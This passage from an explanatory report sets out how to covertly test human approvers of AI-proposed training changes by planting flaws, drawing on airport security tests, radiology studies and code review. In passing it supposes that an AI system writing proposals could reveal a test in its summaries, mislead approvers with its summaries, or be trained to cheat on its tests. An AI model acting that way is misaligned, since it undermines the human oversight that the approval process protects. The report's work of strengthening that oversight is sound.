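Differences between the test bags may also explain some of the gap. About 80 local teams had to buy some of their own materials and assemble their own bags, so some bags were probably easier than others. The comparison shows that local results were unreliable, but not how much of the difference was due to screeners recognising the tests.

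The Inspection office was stricter about secrecy. It told an airport's security director about a test just before it began, tested several checkpoints at once, and left after the first round because it could not reliably stop screeners from warning other checkpoints. Its testers could not return to the same airport until a set period had passed. Inspection excluded a result if the screener had already been tested with the same item. It wrote down all its rules for excluding results before testing began, so that nobody could later discard results they disliked.

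Approvers of training changes can warn each other even faster, since one group chat message reaches all of them. Testers should therefore send the same flaw to several approvers at about the same time and stop using it once word could have spread. They also need to avoid giveaways like the familiar bag. If every planted proposal comes from a new account or lacks the usual links to earlier experiments, approvers will learn to look for that. Before the test, colleagues who won't take part could try to pick out the planted proposals from such outward signs alone. If they do better than guessing, the testers have to disguise the proposals better.

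A planted-flaw test also needs a *sealed record*, a complete account of the test that the testers write in advance and keep from the people being tested. It should contain:

- the exact text of each flaw and the proposal it is in,
- who will receive the proposal, and when,
- what the approver must say for the result to count as a catch,
- which results the testers will exclude,
- how they will withdraw the proposal and confirm that it is gone.

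Someone outside the approver's team should keep the record. The AI system that writes the real proposals shouldn't have access to it either, because it may also write the summaries that approvers read and could mention the test in one.

The testers can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the record before they start, to show later that nobody has edited it. Any edit would change the fingerprint. Before making the fingerprint, the testers should add random characters to the record so that an approver can't guess its contents and check the guess against the fingerprint.

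### Deciding what to smuggle

Testers learn little from a covert test about threats they never tried. Security Operations chose its scenarios mainly by professional judgement, concentrating on procedures that screeners tended to overlook or get wrong. It did not use TSA's formal assessment of the most likely and most harmful attacks. The 2016 edition of that assessment included 20 scenarios that involved smuggling explosives through the lanes where travellers whom TSA considers low-risk get lighter screening. Only one of the 30 scenarios that Security Operations planned for fiscal year 2017 used such a lane.

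It is reasonable to test procedures that people often get wrong, but the office had not recorded why it chose these scenarios, so GAO could not tell how it had weighed common mistakes against dangerous attacks. Inspection did use intelligence about current threats, though its records did not fully explain its choices either. According to the follow-up page for GAO's *Aviation Security*, TSA gave GAO documents in 2019 explaining how both offices would choose future scenarios, and GAO closed the recommendation.

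Laboratories may have their own version of the faster lane. For example, a team might approve small changes after a quick look, or give less scrutiny to an AI system whose last hundred proposals were sound. If testers plant flaws only in large, closely examined proposals, they will get a good catch rate but learn nothing about the route a flaw is most likely to take. They should list the routes to approval and the worst flaws that could get through each one, and record why they chose some and left out others.

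### Findings that nobody acts on

In 2016, TSA headquarters summarised its covert test results every six months and recommended improvements. Airports did not have to adopt them, and headquarters did not check whether they had.

By 2019, TSA had a formal process for dealing with serious weaknesses, but it was slow. Inspection had submitted nine weaknesses since 2015, some unrelated to checkpoints. By September 2018, TSA had closed only one, two years after Inspection submitted it, when the responsible office changed its policy. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years. In one case, finding an office to take responsibility took seven months.

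TSA also reviewed its testing program and concluded that neither the headquarters nor the local results were reliable enough for national analysis. The headquarters results were probably still a better guide than the local ones. According to GAO, TSA stopped using the headquarters tests to check local ones in December 2018 and developed a replacement, Index Testing, in March 2020. The new program tests a selection of airports and tracks detection rates for particular threat items over time.

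Secrecy made the follow-up to the 2025 tests worse. DHS limited access to a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, according to CBS News' *A security warning, buried*. The inspector general repeatedly asked DHS to lift the restriction, without success, and issued the final report on November 1, 2025. Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, testified that the department had implemented every recommendation. In March 2026, the inspector general wrote that he had received no evidence of this. He was also still waiting for the formal response, which was due within 90 days.

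Some secrecy was justified because a public description of the weakness could help an attacker, but the people who could fix it needed to know about it. The sealed record for a planted-flaw test should therefore specify when it will be opened and who must receive the results, including whoever controls the approval process. Otherwise, the approvers may keep missing a flaw that the testers found months earlier.

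### Explosives that got away

Testers can also lose what they plant. In December 2004, French police at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris hid about 150 grams of plastic explosive in a passenger's suitcase to train sniffer dogs. They lost track of the suitcase and did not recover the explosive. In January 2010, Slovak police planted about 90 grams of explosive in the luggage of a man who knew nothing about it. He flew home to Dublin, and Irish police found the explosive in his flat three days later.

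Both teams put a dangerous item into luggage that would leave the airport unless someone intervened. It would have been safer to keep the suitcase at the airport until the police had recovered the explosive and crossed it off a list.

For a planted training change, the hold between approval and the start of training serves this purpose. The system that starts training runs should enforce the hold by blocking every planted change, even if every required person has approved it.

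The simplest block is a list of fingerprints of the planted changes, but it would fail in the same way as the faulty data filter in the earlier example. If a colleague copies the flawed lines into another change, the fingerprint no longer matches. The block should also cover any change built on a planted one, and search new changes for the flawed lines. It will still miss the flaw if an AI system reads the planted proposal and writes the same idea in different code, so the testers should keep planted proposals away from other AI systems where they can.

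The block must not reveal the test, either. If planted changes wait an hour after approval while real ones start at once, approvers will soon work out which were tests. Every approved change should wait the same length of time. If the training system cannot reach the list of planted changes, it should start nothing until it can. Before planting a real flaw, the testers should try all this out by approving a harmless marked change themselves and confirming that it never runs.

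The block stops only the flaws on its list. Approvers who know about it may be tempted to rely on it, so the testers should tell them that it won't stop a natural flaw.

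## Turning catches into a catch rate

After a covert test, the testers use the approver's decisions to work out how good the approver is. Suppose one approver saw 40 planted flaws and 100 clean controls over several months. They stopped 30 of the flaws for the right reason and approved the other ten, so the catch rate is 75%. They also rejected ten of the controls. Experts had checked the controls for natural flaws beforehand, so all ten rejections were mistakes, and the false rejection rate is 10%.

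### How precise 30 out of 40 is

An approver who catches 75% of flaws in the long run could easily catch 27 or 33 in a batch of 40, rather than exactly 30, by luck alone. For 30 out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to 87%. If the true catch rate were below 59%, the approver would have had less than a 2.5% chance of catching 30 or more, and if it were above 87%, less than a 2.5% chance of catching 30 or fewer. The interval for the false rejection rate is about 5% to 18%.

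Many AI evaluations use a quicker method that replaces these exact chances with a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested it on simulated results with known true rates. With 100 questions per test, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which here gives 60% to 86%, and consider the exact method too cautious. The two intervals differ little here, and an organisation that relies on approval as a safeguard can accept the extra caution.

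Both intervals are too wide for an organisation to detect most of the changes it would care about. Suppose the approver takes a course and then catches 34 of the next 40 flaws. Their catch rate has risen from 75% to 85%, but a gap of four or more catches would turn up about a third of the time even if the course had no effect. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many flaws, so the testers would need 160 planted flaws to shrink it from 28 points to 14.

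Suppose the approver catches all 60 planted flaws. The quick method gives a margin of error of zero, which can't be right. The *rule of three* is a better guide. If nothing went wrong in *n* attempts, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 60 flaws that is 3/60, or 5%. An approver who misses one flaw in twenty would still catch 60 in a row about 5% of the time. To show that the miss rate is below 1%, the testers would need 300 planted flaws and no misses.

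### Skill and strictness

An approver can raise their catch rate by getting better at seeing flaws or by rejecting more proposals. *Signal detection theory*, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that each proposal raises some level of suspicion in the approver, who rejects the proposal if that level exceeds a threshold. Flawed proposals raise more suspicion on average, but some sound proposals look more suspicious than some flawed ones.

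The theory has one measure for skill, *d′* ("d-prime"), and one for strictness, *c*. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the catch rate and *F* is the false rejection rate. The function *z* gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a given share of the area lies. That point is 0.674 for 75% and −1.282 for 10%, so *d′* is 0.674 + 1.282, or about 1.96, and *c* is −½(0.674 − 1.282), or about 0.30.

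A *d′* of 1.96 means the average flawed proposal looks almost two standard deviations more suspicious to this approver than the average sound one. If *d′* were zero, the approver could not tell the two apart. *c* measures how far the approver's threshold is from the midpoint between the two averages. Here it is 0.30 standard deviations on the lenient side, so this approver tends to approve when unsure. A negative *c* would mean they tend to reject. The sign depends on which answer the researchers count as "yes". In *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, a negative *c* means someone tends to accept an AI system's advice.

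A second approver catches 90% of the flaws and rejects 25% of the controls. Their catch rate is much higher than the first approver's, but their *d′* is also 1.96. They are only stricter, with a *c* of −0.30. The first approver could match them by rejecting more of the doubtful cases, without learning anything new about flaws.

A third approver with the same *d′* might reject only 1% of the controls and catch 36% of the flaws. Subtracting the false rejection rate from the catch rate, which exposed the approver who rejects everything, gives this approver 35 points and the other two 65 each. Stanislaw and Todorov list that subtraction among the measures that depend on both skill and strictness. It is therefore a poor way to rank honest approvers, though it is still a useful check for cheating.

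What an organisation should do about a falling catch rate depends on whether reviewers have become more lenient or worse at telling good from bad. Quality-control inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, and according to Stanislaw and Todorov, the usual cause is a change in their threshold for calling an item faulty. The remedies that worked for this would have failed if the inspectors had become worse at telling good items from bad. Strictness can also change while the catch rate stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), one AI reviewer's false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% while reviewers as a group kept catching nearly every planted error.

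A low *d′* can result from the review page rather than the approver's lack of skill. If the page hides large files, as in the earlier example, everyone's *d′* will be low. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which describes human monitoring of AI systems as a signal detection task, separates whether people can see the relevant cues from whether they notice them.

The measure *d′* is independent of strictness only if suspicion follows a bell curve for both kinds of proposal, with the same spread. Researchers can't confirm this from approve-or-reject decisions alone, and the equal spread is doubtful if some planted flaws are glaring and others almost invisible. With 40 flaws and 100 controls, the 95% interval for *d′* is roughly 1.4 to 2.5. A perfect score makes *d′* infinite, so researchers often add half a catch and half a false rejection to the counts, and one to each total. In the example, that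 changes *d′* from 1.96 to 1.91.

Testers should also calculate *d′* for each approver before averaging. If they pool equal numbers of decisions from the strictest and most lenient of the three approvers above, the result is about 1.45, although each approver's *d′* is 1.96.

### A thousand real changes

Suppose the three approvers each review 1,000 real changes, of which 10 are flawed, and do as well as they did in the test.

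| Approver | Catch rate | False rejection rate | Flawed changes approved | Sound changes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 36% | 1% | 6.4 | 10 |
| Main example | 75% | 10% | 2.5 | 99 |
| Strict | 90% | 25% | 1.0 | 248 |

The approver in the main example lets through about 2.5 flawed changes and rejects 99 sound ones. An approver as strict as the one in the last row would stop another 1.5 flawed changes but would also reject about 149 more sound ones. That is 99 needless rejections for each extra flaw stopped, compared with about 23 for the step from the first row to the second. Whether 99 is too many depends on how much harm a flaw does. The stricter threshold isn't worthwhile if a flaw only wastes an afternoon of computing, but the organisation might gladly accept the extra rejections if a flaw could teach a model to cheat on its tests.

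*Beyond AI advice* finds that when an AI system is more accurate than the person it advises, a tendency to accept its advice increases the number of correct decisions. This finding alone does not justify lenient approval of a very good AI system's proposals, because counting correct decisions gives a missed flaw the same weight as a needless rejection, which is rarely appropriate for a training change.

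Given the uncertainty in the test, the approver in the main example could have a catch rate anywhere from 59% to 87%, and so would let through between 1.3 and 4.1 of the ten flawed changes. The figure of ten is an assumption, because nobody knows how many real changes are flawed.

### Estimating the flaws that nobody planted

Planted flaws can be used to estimate that number. According to *Software Quality*, Harlan Mills of IBM developed the technique for computer programs. It is based on how biologists count fish. In an example from the textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), biologists tag 1,000 chub and release them into a lake, and fishermen later catch 50 tagged chub and 300 untagged ones. The fishermen caught 5% of the tagged chub, so the 300 are probably about 5% of the untagged ones, which puts the number of untagged chub in the lake at about 6,000.

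Planted flaws take the place of the tagged fish. Mills's estimate is

*N* = *n* × *S* / *s*

where *N* is the total number of natural flaws, *n* the number of natural flaws found, *S* the number of flaws planted and *s* the number of planted flaws found. Suppose that during the test the approver also found six natural flaws in ordinary proposals. Then *N* is 6 × 40 / 30, or 8, so about two natural flaws got through.

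With such small numbers, the estimate is rough even if everything else is right. If the approver catches exactly 75% of natural flaws, finding six flaws is consistent with any total from six to about twelve.

The bigger problem is that natural flaws may be harder to find than planted ones, as they were for AI reviewers of chip designs. If the approver catches 75% of planted flaws but only 40% of natural ones, the six natural flaws they found come from a total of 15. Nine were missed, but Mills's formula gives two. *Fault-Based Testing* compares this mistake to using tagged chub to count trout, which works only if both fish are equally easy to catch.

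*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report by the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, describes a version that needs no planted errors. Two people search the same program separately, and the errors that the first person finds serve as the planted ones. In the report's invented example, a program contains 2,000 errors. One person finds 500 and the other 580, with 170 in common, which gives an estimate of 500 × 580 / 170, or about 1,706. The estimate is too low because both people found mostly the easy errors, so their lists overlapped more than if all the errors had been equally hard to find.

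Sorting the errors by difficulty partly helps. In the same example, separate estimates for the easy and medium errors are exactly right, at 1,200 and 600. There is no estimate for the 200 hard errors, because the second person found none of them.

*Fault-Based Testing* still recommends using an estimate with known weaknesses rather than a guess, and comparing estimates made in different ways. For training changes, a laboratory could compare Mills's figure with what a panel of experts finds when it rereads a sample of approved changes.

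### Eight approvers with five flaws each

Most organisations will want a catch rate for their approvers as a group. Suppose the 40 flaws had gone to eight people, five each, and that they again caught 30. If six people caught all five of theirs and the other two caught none, the 40 flaws would give only eight independent results, one per person. The interval for six successes out of eight is about 35% to 97%, much wider than the 59% to 87% for 30 out of 40.

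Real results will seldom be so extreme. Statisticians measure how alike the results within a group are by the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ (the Greek letter rho). It is 0 if the approver makes no difference and 1 if each approver's results are all the same. The *design effect* then shows how much information the grouping costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of flaws per approver. With five flaws each and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.2, or 1.8. Dividing 40 by 1.8 gives 22, so the 40 results carry about as much information as 22 independent ones. The interval widens to roughly 52% to 91%.

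*Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most values of ρ fall between 0 and 0.20, though the full range is very wide. Nobody has published a value for approvers of training changes. That value could well be higher, since some approvers will run the code and others will read only the summary.

Showing each approver more flaws helps little. If the same eight approvers saw 50 flaws each, the design effect at a ρ of 0.2 would be 10.8, and the 400 results would give about as much information as 37 independent ones. Forty approvers who saw one flaw each would give 40 independent results, slightly more information from a tenth as many results. The correction matters when the testers want to generalise to other approvers. If the eight are the only ones the organisation has, it is more useful to find out which of them miss the most flaws.

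Reusing flaws causes a similar problem. If all eight people see the same five flaws and one is unusually obvious, eight of the 40 results will be too good for the same reason. Chen and colleagues had 4,551 judgments from AI reviewers but only 19 tasks, so they grouped the judgments by task when calculating uncertainty.

### Two approvers for one change

An organisation might require two people to approve each change, so that either can stop it. If each misses 25% of flaws, multiplying the miss rates to get 6.25% gives the share that both will miss only if one person's miss makes the other's no more likely.

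Suppose both approvers see all 40 planted flaws and each misses ten. If their misses were independent, they would have about 2.5 in common. If they actually have six in common, the pair misses 15%, more than twice what the multiplication suggests. For misses with correlation *r*, where each person misses a share *q*, the general formula is

share missed by both = *q*² + *r* × *q*(1 − *q*)

At a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 15.6%. At a correlation of 1, it misses 25%, and the second signature adds nothing.

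This can happen even if the two approvers never talk to each other. Suppose half the flaws are easy and half are hard, and each approver misses 5% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones. Each still misses 25% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each kind, both will miss 0.25% of the easy flaws and 20.25% of the hard ones, or 10.25% of all flaws. That figure would be higher if both read the same misleading AI-written summary, or if the second approver read less carefully after seeing that the first had signed.

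Misses can also overlap less than chance would predict, for example if one approver concentrates on the code and the other on the experiments. Testers can measure the overlap only by sending the same flaws to both approvers and counting how many both miss. They should also count false rejections. If two approvers each reject 10% of clean controls independently, the pair rejects 19%, which is 188 of the 990 sound changes in the earlier example.

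### What counts as a catch

All of this arithmetic depends on counting catches, but some decisions are hard to classify. The sealed record should cover these cases, and two people should score each decision without knowing who made it.

**Rejection for the wrong reason.** Suppose the approver had rejected three of the ten missed flaws because the descriptions were unclear. The catch rate would stay at 75%, and the testers would report the three separately. For *d′*, however, they should count all 33 rejections, because the ten rejected controls are also counted regardless of the approver's reasons. That raises *d′* to 2.22 even though the approver caught no more flaws, so testers should always report the right-reason catch rate alongside *d′*. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the rejection rate and the right-reason catch rate hardly differed, since the AI reviewers named the requirement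 that the recommendation violated in 98% of their catches.

**Partial catches.** An approver may point to the right line but misunderstand what is wrong with it. As with the approver who suspected leakage from a nine-point jump, the comment counts if anyone who followed it up would be bound to find the flaw. "The reward looks wrong when the checks crash" counts, even if the approver thinks the model would get too little reward when it would really get too much. A comment like "The reward code is hard to follow" is too vague to count. If four of the 30 catches were partial, the testers could report 26 full catches (65%) and 30 full or partial ones (75%). Counting each partial catch as half would give a single figure of 70%, but the interval for 30 out of 40 would not apply to it, because that interval assumes each result is either a catch or a miss.

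**Requests for more information.** A question that identifies the flaw should count as a catch if the change can't go ahead without an answer. If the question is vaguer, the testers should send a reply they wrote in advance, in the style of the AI system that supposedly made the proposal, and score the approver's final decision. The reply shouldn't reveal the flaw or include a lie that the real system would be unlikely to tell. Approvers also need a deadline for deciding, because otherwise they could avoid missing any flaws by leaving every difficult proposal open.

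Questions about clean controls take up time too, so the testers should report how often approvers ask them. They can also calculate the rates twice, first counting each initial question as an approval and then as a rejection. Suppose the approver in the main example approved ten flawed proposals and 90 controls, but first asked questions about five of those flawed proposals and 15 of those controls. Counting the questions as rejections gives a catch rate of 87.5%, a false rejection rate of 25% and a *d′* of 1.82. This is close to the original 1.96, so asking questions made the approver stricter but probably no better at telling flawed proposals from sound ones.

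**Severity.** A catch rate of 75% could consist of 26 catches among 30 minor flaws (87%) and four among ten serious ones (40%). The testers should grade each flaw before the test by the harm it would do in a real training run, and report a catch rate for each grade. With only ten serious flaws, though, the 95% confidence interval for that 40% runs from about 12% to 74%. If the approver is there to catch serious flaws, most of the planted flaws should be serious, even if most natural flaws are minor.

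## Why rare flaws are missed: planted cases in radiology

A catch rate from a test may not hold in ordinary work, where flaws are much rarer, although every estimate so far is based on the assumption that it does. People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner measured the effect in 2005 by having people search displays for a target. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*. Other researchers have replicated the effect many times. If it also applies to approvers, a test in which half the proposals are flawed will make them look better at catching rare flaws than they are.

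### Why people miss what is rare

One explanation is that people who seldom see a target want more evidence before they report one. An approver who has read 200 sound proposals might notice an odd line in the next one and assume it is intentional. In the last section's terms, the approver has become more lenient. Another is that people stop searching sooner, so the same approver might close the proposal before reaching the odd line.

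A leading account of the effect combines the two, with one threshold for identifying a target and another for giving up the search. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from other items, *d′*, showed no reliable change. The 1.8 estimate may be too high because small studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals publish mainly striking results.

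Researchers still disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff argued that people who nearly always press the "no" key come to press it out of habit. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation, at least for displays that change during the search. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. An approver could have any of these problems except perhaps the first, since approving a training change takes more than one key press.

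Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback nearly always shows that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. In some tasks, including spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Approvers seldom find out immediately whether they were right, so the effect may be weaker for them than in many laboratory studies.

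### Fifty cancers in ordinary screening

Breast screening is a good place to look for the effect in real work because only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 100 old mammograms (breast X-rays) into a large hospital's screening work over nine months.

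Fifty of the mammograms showed a cancer. Screening had found some of these cancers and a biopsy had confirmed them. Others were on mammograms taken a year or two before screening found the cancer. The original reader had called these mammograms normal, although the cancer was visible in hindsight. The other 50 mammograms came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards.

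The researchers gave each case a fictitious name, date of birth and record number, and kept it out of the official records. They added each case once to the batches that radiologists read hours or days after the women's visits. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience took part, and each case went to only one of them. The radiologists had agreed to join the study, but none reported recognising a planted case. They learned that a case was planted only if they tried to file a final report calling it abnormal.

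The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%. These figures imply that the radiologists read roughly 7,000 real mammograms during the study, about 21 of them with cancer. Even though cases were planted slowly, most of the cancers in the mammograms they read were planted.

Nine months after the last planted case, six of the 14 radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory in about three hours. They knew this was a study, and half the cases in this session had cancer.

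The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers (15 of 50) in the clinic, but an average of only 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the clinic had missed, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible enough for the clinic's readers to have caught them.

The false positive rate, which corresponds to an approver's false rejection rate, was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. The difference could be chance, but it would also fit with the radiologists being more willing to report a cancer in the laboratory. A change of threshold probably explains only part of the drop in misses, however. If the radiologists' skill had stayed the same, the rise in false positives would have cut misses from 30% to about 23%, but they fell to 12%. Their *d′* also appears to have risen, from 1.37 to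 1.79, although with 50 cancers and 50 normal cases this too could be chance.

The two settings differed in more than rarity. In the laboratory, radiologists did the task in a single sitting, with no real patients and no other clinical duties. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, since radiologists should try harder when they believe a patient's health is at stake. That is reasonable, but radiologists can still be more tired or distracted during ordinary work, even if they care more about it.

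A cleaner experiment would be very hard to run. If the researchers had raised the share of cancers in the clinic to even 10%, the radiologists would have noticed at once. In a laboratory version with cancers at 1%, they would have had to read thousands of normal mammograms.

### Studies that found no effect, or the reverse

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues reported that the prevalence of abnormal cases made no difference to how well 14 readers interpreted medical images in a laboratory. The planned prevalence ranged from about 2% to about 33%, according to the grant description on Grantome, a database of research grants.

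The study measured performance by the *area under the curve*, which is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal case more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. This area does not depend on how suspicious a case must look before the radiologist calls the patient back. If a radiologist becomes less suspicious of every case by the same amount, the ranking of cases and the area stay the same, but more cancers fall below that threshold.

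Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2007), in *The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, reexamined the 2003 data to see whether prevalence had changed the readers' confidence ratings. According to Evans and colleagues, the ratings did change, in a way that fits a shift in threshold. The 2003 result is therefore compatible with a rise in misses.

Reed, Ryan and colleagues tested expectation alone in *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*. They split 22 experienced radiologists into three groups and gave each group the same 30 chest X-rays, 15 of them abnormal. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, they found no evidence that expectations about prevalence affected the radiologists' interpretations. But each group had only about seven people, and whatever the radiologists expected, they soon saw that abnormal X-rays were common.

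*The "laboratory" effect* (2008) is harder to reconcile with the results from planted cancers. In a laboratory, nine radiologists reread mammograms they had earlier read in the clinic, along with others that were new to them. They had done better and differed less from one another in the clinic. Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013) point out in *Screening Mammography* that radiologists in earlier studies of this kind sometimes had extra images or computer assistance in the clinic that they lacked in the laboratory. That advantage could easily have outweighed any harm from the rarity of cancers.

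In Soh and colleagues' study, readers had the same information in the test as in practice, except in one condition that left out earlier mammograms. Ten readers each reread 200 of their own past cases, and their overall accuracy tended to be higher in the test, possibly because they found more cancers. But the researchers had aimed to include ten cancers that each reader had originally caught and ten that they had missed, a much higher share of misses than in practice. A reader who catches most cancers would probably catch more than half of these the second time, even in an unchanged setting. The study is therefore weak evidence that tests improve detection.

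These studies make it likely that rarity changes what radiologists are willing to report, but its effect on their skill is uncertain. They also suggest that what people have available to them can matter more than how rare the targets are. This is another reason to let approvers use their usual tools during a test.

### Errors in written reports

Other researchers have planted errors in radiologists' written reports instead. Gertz and colleagues in Cologne put 150 errors into 100 of 200 reports, with at most three per report, according to *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America. The errors included missing words, wrong insertions, spelling mistakes and mix-ups of left and right. Six radiologists and GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, then looked for the errors.

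The two senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors on average, and the better of the two caught 94.7%. The two attending radiologists (qualified specialists) and the two residents (doctors in training) averaged 80.0%. GPT-4 caught 82.7%.

GPT-4's score is now mainly of historical interest, and scores vary greatly from one set of errors to another. In April 2026, Shen, Wu and colleagues reported a similar study of Chinese emergency reports in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. The newer GPT-4o found only 33.1% of 127 planted errors. The best of five models, DeepSeek-R1, found 51.2%.

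On a smaller set of 100 reports with 64 errors, DeepSeek-R1 found 60.9% of the errors, and 84.4% after the researchers added six sample reports to its instructions. Twelve radiologists read the same 100 reports and caught between 35.9% and 93.8% of the errors. A catch rate for radiologists therefore depends heavily on who takes the test.

In both studies, the proofreaders' only task was to find errors and they knew they were being measured, whereas the mammographers in the covert insertion work came across planted cancers while diagnosing patients. Hall (2024), in *Can GPT-4 Improve Accuracy in Radiology Reports?*, notes that Gertz and colleagues thought these conditions might have raised the detection rates. Shen and colleagues say the same of their own study, and warn that rates from a set enriched with errors don't represent routine practice.

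Rarity may be a smaller part of the problem here than in screening. Shen and colleagues also ran DeepSeek-R1 on 800 real reports. They confirmed 117 errors among the 207 reports it flagged, and they treat this as an error rate of 14.6%. The true rate is higher if the model missed any errors. Putting errors in half the reports therefore made them at most about three and a half times as common as usual, while cancer in the mammography laboratory was more than 150 times as common as in the clinic.

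If an organisation tells its approvers that some proposals contain flaws and asks them to find them, it measures how well they find flaws they expect. The result is still useful as an optimistic estimate of how well they do in routine review. If approvers miss 40% of serious flaws when they know flaws are present, they are unlikely to do better in routine review.

### Precise numbers or rare flaws

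Measuring the catch rate precisely requires many planted flaws, but adding them makes flaws more common, which can raise the catch rate. Suppose an approver reviews 1,000 real proposals every three months, and 1% of them are flawed. If the testers add 53 proposals with planted flaws, 63 of the 1,053 proposals will be flawed, or 6%.

Suppose also that the approver responds to rarity like the participants in the 2005 experiment, who missed 30% of targets when the prevalence was 1% and 16% when it was 10%. At 6%, the miss rate would be around 20%. The approver would then catch 70% of flaws in ordinary work but about 80% during the test, because the testers have made flaws six times as common.

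Planting fewer flaws reduces this distortion but takes longer. Every row of the table assumes that the approver catches about 80% of the planted flaws, so only the number of flaws affects the interval.

| Planted flaws in three months | Share of proposals with a flaw | 95% interval after three months | Time to plant 53 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5% | 28% to 99% | 2 years 8 months |
| 20 | 2.9% | 56% to 94% | 8 months |
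| 53 | 6.0% | 66% to 89% | 3 months |

At the highest rate, the interval after three months still includes 70%, the figure the testers want to know. If they continue for a year and the approver catches 170 of 212 flaws, the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%. It then excludes 70%, because the extra flaws make the estimate more precise but don't correct its bias.

The testers could keep prevalence at 1% by adding sound proposals along with the 53 flawed ones. But they would need about 5,250 sound ones, and an approver with six times as much to read would probably read less carefully.

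They could also leave the planting rate at 6% permanently. The approver would then catch about 80% of flaws for as long as the planting continued. Airports use threat image projection partly for this purpose. The approver would probably also reject more sound changes. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, participants in a simulated screening task found more targets when researchers inserted fake ones. In the second experiment, however, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants became no better at telling targets from normal cases. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods that Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried for curing the prevalence effect, including slower responses and two people searching together. Only bursts of trials with common targets and feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms.

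Suppose permanently planting flaws raises our approver's false rejection rate from 8% to 14%. Among 1,000 real proposals, ten of which have natural flaws, the approver stops one more flawed proposal and rejects about 59 more sound ones.

If the organisation plants heavily for a short time and then stops, it can try to correct the measured catch rate. If the approver catches 80% of flaws and rejects 14% of sound proposals during planting, *d′* is 1.92. In the months without planting, almost every proposal is sound, so the share the approver rejects is close to the false rejection rate. If that share is 8% and *d′* has not changed, the catch rate in those months should be about 70%.

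The mammography study provides a rough check on this method. Using the laboratory results and the clinic's false positive rate, the same calculation predicts that the radiologists would miss about 17% of cancers in the clinic, but they missed 30%. The correction goes in the right direction but is far too small, so testers should treat the corrected detection rate as an upper estimate and check it by planting some flaws at a low rate all year round.

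Testers also need to consider how common each kind of flaw is. In *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and for any member of a broader category. When both kinds of target were equally common, people missed 9% of the specific objects and 23% of the category targets. When category targets made up a fifth of the total, people missed 5% of the specific objects and 37.5% of the category targets. A tester who plants four data leaks for every weakened safety practice could therefore make approvers better at finding leaks and worse at noticing that someone has dropped a safety test.

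## What expert reviewers catch when errors are planted in code and in papers

An approver has to work out what a training change would do before judging whether it is flawed, whereas a radiologist knows what a cancer looks like before opening the image. Code reviewers and journal referees have the same problem as approvers, and researchers have tested both groups by planting errors in code and papers.

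In one such test, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can exploit). None of the developers found all seven, and more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of the difference between them probably came from how readily they reported a flaw rather than from skill.

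These developers knew they were looking for security flaws. Approvers often have no such hint, and several experiments have tested how much difference a hint makes.

### A textbook flaw and an unfamiliar one

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about security.

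Eighty participants received a version open to *SQL injection*. The code pasted whatever a user typed into a database command, so an attacker could type part of a command and change what the database did. The other 66 received a version that let employees buy extra days of holiday but never checked that the number of days was positive. Someone who "bought" minus five days would receive money. Both flaws occur because the code uses input without checking it, and both are easy to fix.

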